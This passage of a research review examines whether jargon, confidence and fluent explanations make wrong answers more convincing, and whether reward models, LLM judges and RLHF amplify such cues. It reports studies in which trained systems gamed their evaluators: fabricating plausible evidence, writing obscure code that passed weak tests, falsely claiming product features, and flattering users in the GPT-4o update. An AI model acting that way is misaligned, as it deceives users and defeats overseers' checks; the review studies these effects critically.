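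Equations had less consistent effects. In mathematics and logic, people trusted them about as much as citations. The researchers also ranked combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout by how well trust in wrong answers held up compared with right ones. Equations appeared in five of the ten combinations where trust held up best and in all ten where it held up worst. With 126 combinations, each average rests on few ratings, so the ranking may be largely chance and does not show that adding an equation reliably makes a wrong answer more believable.

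These equations were also part of the argument. In an example about investments, the explanation supported its recommendation with a standard formula for comparing returns with risk. Eriksson's equation, by contrast, had nothing to do with the research it accompanied. A reader who trusts a relevant formula may accept a wrong answer, but not because of irrelevant detail.

Kim and colleagues list jargon among the features they did not study. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, compared technical and plain wording, but in explanations the researchers wrote themselves. The explanations described a security technology that keeps programs and data in a protected part of a computer. In the first survey, 469 people read that this technology would protect their personal data in a medical study and in a smart home device. The technical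 version referred to protecting the "confidentiality and integrity" of the data, and the plain version expressed the same idea in everyday words.

Plain wording helped people understand who could see the data, although the effect was statistically significant in only one of the four scenarios. The technical version did not make people feel safer or more willing to use the products, and in one scenario the plain version made them feel significantly safer. This fits Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that jargon made only circular explanations more satisfying, since the explanations in this study described what the technology does. The study is weak evidence about how people would react to jargon in an AI system's answer, where they might expect technical language or have other reasons to trust the source.

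A direct test would show people the same AI answers, half of them wrong, either unchanged, with an irrelevant technical sentence added, or with a plain sentence of the same length added. If the technical sentence raised satisfaction but not agreement, it would mainly affect how people feel about the explanation. If it raised agreement with wrong answers, it would also lead people to make mistakes.

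### Simplified science summaries

AI systems can also make a text easier to read. In 2024, David Markowitz compared the short summaries that scientists write for general readers of the journal PNAS with a language model's summaries of the same papers. The model's summaries used simpler language, and people who read them judged the scientists to be more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent.

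The last result differs from Oppenheimer's finding that students mostly rated authors as more intelligent when the text was easier to read. Readers may expect difficult language from scientists but not from a student writing an essay. The result does fit Fick and colleagues' concern that avoiding jargon can make an author seem less expert.

Markowitz also found that people who read the model's simpler summaries understood the research better and described it in more detail in their own words. Shorter sentences and more familiar words can improve understanding, whereas the polished lectures raised students' confidence but usually not their test scores.

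His test does not resolve Scharrer and colleagues' concern about overconfidence, because someone can correctly report what a study found without being able to judge whether the study was sound.

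## Do reward models and AI judges learn these cues from human ratings?

Reward models respond to superficial features of answers, but their scores don't simply reproduce human raters' preferences. A reward model learns from choices between answers and then scores new answers while developers train an AI system. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in jargon. The models scored the version with jargon higher about half the time, while people chose it only about a fifth of the time.

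### A prediction about jargon

Cruz and Lombrozo end their paper on jargon by suggesting that the training data for language models may capture the cues people respond to when they read explanations. Jargon is one such cue, so models that can identify it might use it by default. They consider this a problem because the explanations people prefer don't necessarily help them learn, and people are unlikely to be on guard against the difference. Jargon may also lead people to stop looking for information too early.

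The prediction concerns training data in general. A language model could pick up jargon by imitating scientific papers, even if no reader found the jargon satisfying. Human ratings could increase jargon more directly, but only if people choose answers with jargon, a reward model learns this preference from their choices, and an AI system trained with that reward model then uses more jargon. Researchers can test the first two steps without training a new system.

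Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. This suggests that raters often won't favour jargon, and that when they do, it will mainly be in answers that leave out the step between cause and effect.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better. Developers train a reward model on these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

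Reward models commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A lead of one point makes it 73 per cent, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gives to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.11 if p is 90 per cent and 2.30 if p is 10 per cent. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared this method with several alternatives in *Skywork-Reward* and found it consistently worked best.

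The formula uses only which answer won, not the reason. Suppose a reward model could detect nothing about an answer except whether it contained jargon. In a sample of training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, answers with jargon won 54.4 per cent of the pairs in which only one answer had it. The model would then learn to give jargon this bonus:

bonus = ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18

This bonus is small, since a plain answer that was one point better for other reasons would still lead by 0.82 points. But if two answers were otherwise equal, the one with jargon would get the higher score every time, even though answers with jargon won only 54.4 per cent of the pairs in the data. Counting how often a reward model scores jargon higher can therefore make a slight bias look large.

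A real reward model processes the whole answer, so it won't necessarily reward jargon. If raters prefer answers with jargon only because those answers are more accurate, a model that can detect accuracy will reward accuracy instead. A model that can't may use jargon as a substitute, and will then also reward it in answers that are no more accurate.

### Testing reward models with rewritten answers

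Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features of answers: jargon, length, list-like structure, vagueness and flattery. For the first three, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature again. In one jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both.

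Three people compared each pair of answers, and the majority's pick counted as the human choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these choices with those of four reward models, all trained on data that Liu and colleagues assembled. They also tested three LLM judges, which are language models that rate or compare answers in place of a person.

The study measured how often a model prefers the version in which one feature has been exaggerated (the skew rate) and how often its choice differs from the human majority's (the miscalibration rate). A good reward model would have a miscalibration rate near zero, but its skew rate should match people's, because the exaggerated version is sometimes better.

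| Exaggerated feature | Reward models' skew rate | People's skew rate | Reward models' miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below about 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | About 13% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |

The miscalibration rate for length is an inference from the average of 39.4 per cent across all five features.

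The reward models did not show people's clear preference for plain words. They chose jargon much more often than people did, but slightly less than half the time, so they had no general preference for jargon either.

The reward models' miscalibration rate for jargon is no better than chance. If their choices had been unrelated to people's, the two would have disagreed on about 49 per cent of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). Always choosing the plain version would have produced disagreement on only 20.9 per cent.

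Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the average correlation between the five features and the choices was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices, but the two correlations also have opposite signs.

These averages are a poor guide to preferences about jargon. If one answer in every pair has more jargon and the order of the answers is balanced, the correlation is roughly twice the skew rate, minus one. That gives about −0.58 for people and −0.05 for the average reward model, so people strongly dislike jargon, while the reward model's preferences are nearly unrelated to it. The reward model's positive average must come from other features, such as structure.

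The LLM judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all three. The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose flattering answers about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

### How reliable is the comparison with people?

The samples were small. After the researchers excluded ties and split votes, 91 jargon pairs remained, and the human skew rate corresponds to 19 of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate is about 14 to 30 per cent. The gap between people and reward models is 27 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 13 to 40. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

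The raters also often disagreed. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three raters made the same choice on only about 29 of the 91 pairs. As a rough estimate, a single rater chose jargon about 30 per cent of the time, and the majority vote reduced this to 21 per cent. If that 30 per cent chance applied to every pair, a second group of three raters would reach a different majority on about a third of them. No reward model could match such a majority every time, so a miscalibration rate of 50 per cent is less bad than it seems.

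The people who compared the jargon pairs may not be typical readers. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited them in Britain and the United States through the research-recruitment company Prolific. All had passed Prolific's assessment for AI work and had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them less tolerant of needless jargon. For vagueness, the researchers did the rating themselves because many of the questions required specialist knowledge. The human figures for vagueness are less trustworthy because these raters knew what was being tested.

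The rewriting instructions also favoured the plain version. GPT-4o was told to adapt the jargon version to "a technically proficient audience" and to make the plain version easy for non-experts to understand. Most of the raters were probably closer to the second audience. GPT-4o was also told to change nothing else when it lengthened answers, but not when it added jargon, so the jargon versions may have differed in tone or precision too.

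A more serious limitation is that the rewriting added jargon only to adequate answers, not to answers with a missing step. People's dislike of the jargon versions is therefore what we would expect from Cruz and Lombrozo's results, and the experiment didn't test whether reward models, like people, overrate circular explanations with jargon. Researchers could test this by having reward models score Cruz and Lombrozo's explanations.

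### Whose preferences were in the training data?

Liu and colleagues' breakdown of the whole collection shows that most of the labels came from other models, so the figure of 54.4 per cent may not show that the reward models learned about jargon from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the figure from a sample of 2,500 training pairs and describe the choices in these pairs as human.

| Who or what supplied the labels | Pairs | Share |
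|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People who rated answers for helpfulness and other qualities | 7,221 | 9% |
| People who labelled harmful requests and refusals | 6,709 | 8% |

These numbers are for the first version of the collection. The reward models in the experiment used a later version, which may differ slightly.

Even some of the human labels came from a rule rather than a choice between explanations. For the pairs about harmful requests, Liu and colleagues ranked a refusal above an answer if the request was harmful, and below it if the request was harmless. Only about 9 per cent of the collection reflects people's ratings of how helpful an answer was, so the rate of 54.4 per cent is weak evidence that people like jargon.

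ArmoRM's labels may contain errors that no human rater made. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small language model higher than those from larger ones. They suspected a bias and lowered the small model's scores by hand when choosing which pairs to keep. A new reward model trained on such labels could learn ArmoRM's errors along with whatever ArmoRM had learned from people.

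The subject matter of the training data is another possible explanation. Half of the pairs with ArmoRM's labels were about mathematics, and another 14 per cent were about programming. Good answers in these subjects often need technical terms, so a reward model could learn to associate such terms with good answers. It could then apply that association to a question about exercise, where a plain answer would be better. The association would therefore be misleading in the experiment, which used general questions from Chatbot Arena.

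Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason why choices in the training data might differ from those in the experiment. The answers in ordinary pairs also differ in ways other than jargon, so the jargon is less noticeable than when the experiment isolates it. The same person, with the same values, could choose an accurate answer despite its jargon in the training data and reject jargon in the experiment.

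Further training on examples in which the answer with jargon loses changed the learned preference, bringing the reward models' choices closer to people's. This supports the idea that the training data is partly at fault.

### What people choose in conversations

Some of these cues still come partly from human raters. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports on a larger project in which people talked to two anonymous AI models and chose the one they preferred. It covers 51 models and 50,769 choices up to June 2026. Prolific calculated how each feature affected an answer's odds of winning, after controlling for the models' overall strength.

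Longer answers were slightly less likely to win, with the odds multiplied by 0.96 for each standard deviation of extra length. An increase of one standard deviation in how well an answer achieved the user's goal multiplied the odds by 1.28. People therefore seem to reward useful content but not length itself. This fits the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which people usually chose the shorter version and reward models usually chose the longer one.

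In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues found a preference for longer explanations, but each participant read only long or only short ones. Someone who sees two answers to the same question may more easily notice that one is padded.

People did reward flattery, however, and an extra standard deviation of flattery multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.12. They also slightly preferred unjustified confidence to appropriate doubt. A reward model that learned these preferences would be reproducing people's choices correctly, so better training on the same choices would not remove the problem.

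The results for flattery also show how a reward model could exaggerate a human preference. Without the control for model strength, extra flattery multiplied the odds by 1.33. This is a bonus of about 0.29 on the Bradley–Terry formula's logarithmic scale, compared with 0.11 after the control. A reward model that could not separate flattery from the other qualities of flattering models would learn the larger bonus. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be flattering, but such models would make flattery look less successful, so the reason remains unclear.

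Prolific reports no result for jargon. Language models scored the features of each conversation, so errors in their scores may have affected the estimates. Prolific also sells access to human raters, so it has an interest in showing that their judgement is good.

### AI judges and explanations of forecasts

Developers also use LLM judges to label training data, as with the GPT-4 labels above, so a judge's biases can become part of a reward model. *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (2024) reported that judges relied too heavily on the predictions and explanations they received. Explanations had more influence when they sounded authoritative or confident.

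In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help judges make better decisions. A statistical model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explained its forecast for each of 60 weeks. The explanations described how much each input, such as the previous week's consumption, had contributed to the forecast. The same two language models then acted as the judges, making 2,730 judgements across five experiments.

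In one experiment, the judges estimated how large the forecast's error was. All of them saw the data, and some also saw an explanation of either the correct week or a different week.

| What the judges saw | Correct estimates | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Data and the correct explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Data and another week's explanation | 45.8% | 3.90 |

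Neither kind of explanation clearly improved accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. But the rise with another week's explanation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051), and the lack of a significant difference between the two kinds of explanation doesn't show that their effects were equal. In another experiment with the same task, adding an explanation to the full data did not significantly raise confidence.

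The clearest effect came when the researchers corrupted the consumption data, which made the forecasts unreliable. The judges recognised 30 per cent of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation, but only 15 per cent with one. The explanations described the corrupted inputs as if nothing were wrong.

Explanations also made judges slightly more likely to call the reliable forecasts reliable, from 95.0 to 98.3 per cent. The judges may therefore have become more willing to trust every forecast without becoming worse at telling the two kinds apart. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It measures the ability to tell them apart with d′:

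d′ = z(share of reliable forecasts called reliable) − z(share of unreliable forecasts called reliable)

Here z converts a percentage into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Calculated from the averages, d′ barely changed, from about 1.12 without explanations to 1.08 with them. The judges mainly became less likely to flag forecasts as unreliable. This could still be a problem if an unreliable forecast does more harm than a false alarm.

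The study had no human participants, although the judges were meant to stand in for non-expert readers. It used only one household, one forecasting model and two language models that newer models have since surpassed. The accuracy estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

### Explanations of answers about images

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, used signal detection theory with newer and more varied judges, 14 models that could process both images and text. Each judge saw an image, such as a medical scan or chart, along with a question about it and an answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones appeared either alone or with a supporting explanation.

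| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges accept more right answers and more wrong ones. On average, the judges' ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because the two increases partly offset each other, so accuracy alone does not show most of the effect.

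The persuasive arguments worked no better than plain justifications. Cai and colleagues tested 41 persuasion techniques and found that arguments with more rhetoric did not mislead the judges more. Marusich and colleagues also found that exaggerated wording did not make people rely more on an AI system's predictions.

The effect also appeared on questions that the judges could usually answer themselves. Cai and colleagues paired 70 easy questions with wrong answers. The judges answered 93 per cent of these questions correctly on their own. They rejected 84 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but 77 per cent when they saw a persuasive one. In the main experiment, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

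Content mattered more here than Lukassen and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Explanations without specific content made judges slightly less willing to accept answers. Explanations borrowed from a different question made them much less willing, and raised rejection of right answers by about 31 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues found an increase in judges' confidence in their own estimates, whereas this study measured whether judges accepted an answer. The explanations Lukassen and colleagues took from another week may also have resembled the correct ones, because they described the same household and the same kinds of input. An explanation of a different image would be easier to recognise as irrelevant.

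These judges therefore responded to specific support for an answer, which is often reasonable because a good explanation may contain evidence the judge had overlooked. But they mistakenly gave explanations of wrong answers about as much weight as explanations of right ones.

Neither study traced this tendency to human ratings. If correct claims in ordinary text come with coherent reasons more often than false ones do, a language model could learn to associate coherent reasons with correctness before any rater compares its answers. To show that ratings contribute, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training on them.

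## Do systems trained on approval become more convincing without becoming more correct?

Training on approval sometimes makes systems more convincing without making them more correct, mainly when the people or reward models judging the answers cannot check them. The best-known evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which found that evaluators accepted more of a system's wrong answers after such training. Critics have since argued that faults in the set-up inflated the result. No published experiment appears to have tested whether training on approval increases irrelevant technical detail.

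### How training enlarges a small preference

A system that pursued high scores without limit might drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is a measure of how much the probabilities of the system's answers have changed (the KL divergence), and β is the strength of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem, although they use β for the inverse of the penalty's strength. The ideal system multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a feature adds a fixed bonus to the reward, and answers with and without it are otherwise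 alike, then:

new odds of the feature = old odds × exp(bonus/β)

A bonus of 0.18 for jargon would match training data in which answers with jargon won 54.4 per cent of the relevant pairs. If the starting model uses jargon in 10 per cent of its answers, the odds of jargon are 1 to 9.

| Penalty strength (β) | Odds multiplied by | Answers with jargon after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
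| 0.1 | 6.0 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 36.6 | 80% |

A preference that barely shows in raters' choices can therefore produce a strong habit. This calculation is only an illustration, because it holds everything else equal and real training only approximates the ideal solution. The assumed bonus may also be wrong, since the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested scored jargon higher slightly less than half the time. If the bonus were negative, the same formula would make jargon rarer.

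The result also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

Shapira and colleagues show that, when answers also differ in other ways, a feature spreads if the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among answers that have it than among those that don't. This average gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring answers with jargon could make jargon spread even if most answers with jargon scored poorly. The change is small for a feature that the starting model almost never or almost always uses. They were studying sycophancy, which they define as affirming a user's belief even when it is wrong. In their computational experiments, the rewards often favoured agreement, and the systems' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

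### Longer answers

Length is the clearest early example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on three sets of preferences. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, they grouped answers of similar length and compared scores before and after training within each group, where any gain could not come from length.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The last two columns show how often LLM judges chose the trained system's answer over the starting model's.

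| Source of the preferences | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of the reward gain due to length | Wins with the learned reward | Wins with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices between answers to general questions | 100, 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes on technical questions | 203, 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| Automatically generated preferences about conversations | 59, 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

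(Tokens are words or parts of words.) The 98 per cent figure is uncertain because few answers to those questions had similar lengths before and after training. A version with a stronger penalty, whose answers overlapped more in length with those from before training, gave 85 per cent.

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Much of the bias therefore appeared before the systems were optimised for reward. Raising the penalty from 0.04 to 0.12 reduced the average length from 230 tokens to 120 in the first setting, as the formula implies, but made almost no difference in the other two.

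The extra length may have been more than padding. LLM judges may favour long answers, but when Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, it won only 48 per cent of comparisons in the first setting and 52 per cent in the third. The systems trained on length alone won more often, even though their answers were shorter. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so these systems had to reach the extra length by being more descriptive.

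Researchers have since developed several corrections for length, which *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes as the best-studied superficial feature that preference training can amplify. Such training can also shorten answers, because a system can learn whichever style distinguishes the preferred answers. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a model that already answered without giving reasons went from 28 words to 15 after one common method of preference training, because the preferred answers in the training data were short.

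### Confident answers

People also approve of confident answers, and confidence can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another rated their overall quality. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error.

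The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated strongly with rated quality (0.68), though people may see answers as more assertive because they are good. In a separate experiment in the same paper, factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did. Training a reward model on such ratings would teach it to favor accuracy less strongly than the raters' instructions might suggest.

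The evidence that training on approval makes systems more assertive is much weaker. Hosking and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B, which was fine-tuned on preference scores in a different way. Llama 2 was more assertive at the same level of rated quality, but the models also differed in size and training data, and two of the three researchers worked for Cohere. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. Llama 2 was also not confident in every situation. In one example, it responded to an ordinary request for a sloe gin recipe with warnings about safety and the law.

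*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of habits in models' wording, reports that Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The models then made more factual errors and affirmed more false beliefs, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. This shows that training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate, but not how much warmer training on ordinary ratings would make a model sound.

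### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen and colleagues tested whether people became worse at judging a system after it was trained with RLHF. In the reading task, the system chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

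For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgements of arguments about reading passages. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Wrong answers approved before and after |
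|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The systems' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the system got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. Most evaluators made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people cannot explain it either. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

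Before training, the reading system often gave irrelevant evidence, or started by arguing for one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case it used made-up economic figures to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The figures were false but relevant to the answer, unlike a sentence about brain regions that adds nothing to an explanation.

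The programs became harder to read, with more complex structure and fewer separate functions. Evaluators could not easily follow them, so they relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The difficulty therefore helped raise approval, because it discouraged the kind of inspection that would have found the errors.

Wen and colleagues measured error rates under time limits that other researchers had used, and people with more time might have noticed more of the mistakes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people cannot read in three minutes.

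### Problems with the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined that paper's code and found serious problems. The reward models scored answers without access to the story, so the scores could reflect only how plausible an argument sounded. The system was given only the start of each story during training. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate, that excerpt didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the system gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

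They then gave the system and the general reward model the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the system reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. With the new model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full stories accounts for most of the improvement. But even with the shortened stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests the original result also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

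The programming task had a milder version of the flaw. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the limited information as a realistic part of human evaluation. That is realistic for some questions, but developers would normally try to avoid training a system on questions it cannot answer. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is better evidence about what happens when a system cannot increase its reward by being right, which leaves more persuasive arguments as one of the few ways to do so.

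The rerun doesn't show whether wrong answers became more convincing, because it involved no human evaluators. The improved system still got 28 per cent of its answers wrong, and people might have found those answers harder to reject than the starting model's mistakes, even though there were fewer of them.

### Empty phrases and misleading claims

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an AI assistant that helped people choose a product in a simulated shop. Customers could see the products' prices but not their features, so they could not check the assistant's claims about them. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the feature a customer wanted. The table shows how often it claimed that the cheapest product had that feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

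| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80 per cent of the assistant's answers received the highest satisfaction rating. The change was not mainly due to confusion about the products. The researchers estimated the model's belief from the probability it gave to a statement in a multiple-choice question, and compared this with what it told the customer:

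index = 1 − |correlation between estimated belief and stated claim|

The index is 0 if a model's claims follow its beliefs exactly and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF because the model's claims changed much more than its estimated beliefs did.

Liang and colleagues also counted four habits. Empty rhetoric is attractive language without substance, and weasel words are vague qualifications such as "many experts say". Paltering means using true statements to mislead, such as by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Unverified claims are assertions without evidence. The researchers estimated how each habit affected the value customers got from their choices, with negative numbers indicating harm.

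| Habit | Reported increase after RLHF | Effect on the customer's outcome before RLHF | Effect after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Empty rhetoric is the closest of the four habits to irrelevant technical detail, since both add words without adding reasons. It became much more common but did no measurable harm to customers' choices. A system can therefore learn a habit that makes its answers worse to read without leading people to worse decisions. The harm in this experiment came from misleading or unsupported claims. These estimates are correlations between habits and outcomes, so they may partly reflect other differences between the answers.

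The increases were much smaller on two other sets of questions, at about 8 to 10 per cent for a range of AI advisers and 4 to 10 per cent for political topics. The counts are also uncertain. A language model labelled the habits and agreed with the majority of human labellers 70 to 90 per cent of the time. But the human labellers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. The claims about product features are more reliable evidence because they are easier to classify.

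### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened outside the laboratory when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

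The update included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Similarly, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that answers matching a user's stated view often earned higher preference ratings.

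OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. Most of its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' positive response, which it later called the wrong decision. A company that trains a system to win approval, and then judges the training by approval, can mistake a more flattering system for a better one.

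OpenAI described its account as an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI published no comparison of factual accuracy before and after the update, so the case shows that a system became more pleasing in harmful ways, but not whether its answers to factual questions became less correct. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in practice, but they distinguish it from optimising for the ratings of paid annotators, which most of the experiments above tried to imitate.

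### When approval rewards correct answers

The mechanism that spreads jargon also spreads anything else people reward, including correct content. In Prolific's comparison of chatbots, achieving the user's goal improved an answer's chances more than flattery did. Suppose a reward model gives correct answers a one-point bonus and the starting model is right half the time. With β at 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. If jargon and correctness were unrelated, the same training would also raise jargon from 10 to 40 per cent of answers, so the system would be almost always right but often needlessly technical.

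This depends on the reward model recognising correct answers and on the starting model sometimes producing them. If either condition fails, only the other bonuses have an effect. That would explain why the reading system became more accurate after Chandna and colleagues supplied the stories.

Developers can also avoid relying on approval by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems or code that passes tests. This is now common in training for reasoning tasks. Wen and colleagues report in an appendix that when they rewarded systems for correctness instead of approval, the systems became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

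Even a checkable reward depends on the quality of the check. The programming system that learned to mislead evaluators was rewarded for passing just two easy tests. Checking the final answer also reveals little about the explanation. In one round of training on questions about images, *ContextRL* (2026) reports that 8.9 per cent of all responses reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. By its counts, that is about 15 per cent of the responses with the right answer. A language model identified the faults, so the exact share is uncertain.

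An irrelevant sentence about the brain would not change such a reward if the final answer stayed the same. But many requests for explanations, such as why crushed sweets give off light, have no short answer that a program can easily check. Companies also usually combine several kinds of reward. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things it considers. Checkable rewards may therefore make a system's conclusions more accurate while approval still shapes how it explains them.

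### Does training increase technical detail?

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how reward models score jargon, but not whether a system would learn to add it. The missing experiment would compare how much irrelevant technical detail a system adds to its explanations before and after training on approval.

Hosking and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. One of their instructions to models was to use "complex language, long words and technical terms", as an expert would. These answers received slightly higher quality ratings, so training on the ratings might make answers more technical. But the technical style had no significant effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported. The researchers also found fewer errors in the more complex answers, so the raters may have been rewarding better content. The instruction did not ask for irrelevant detail, and nobody trained a system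 on the results.

Even if systems trained on approval turn out to use more technical language, approval may not be the cause, since they could have learned it from scientific papers. Researchers have found that language models overuse certain words in scientific writing, but *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes the mechanism as unsettled.

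## What makes judgements depend less on these cues?

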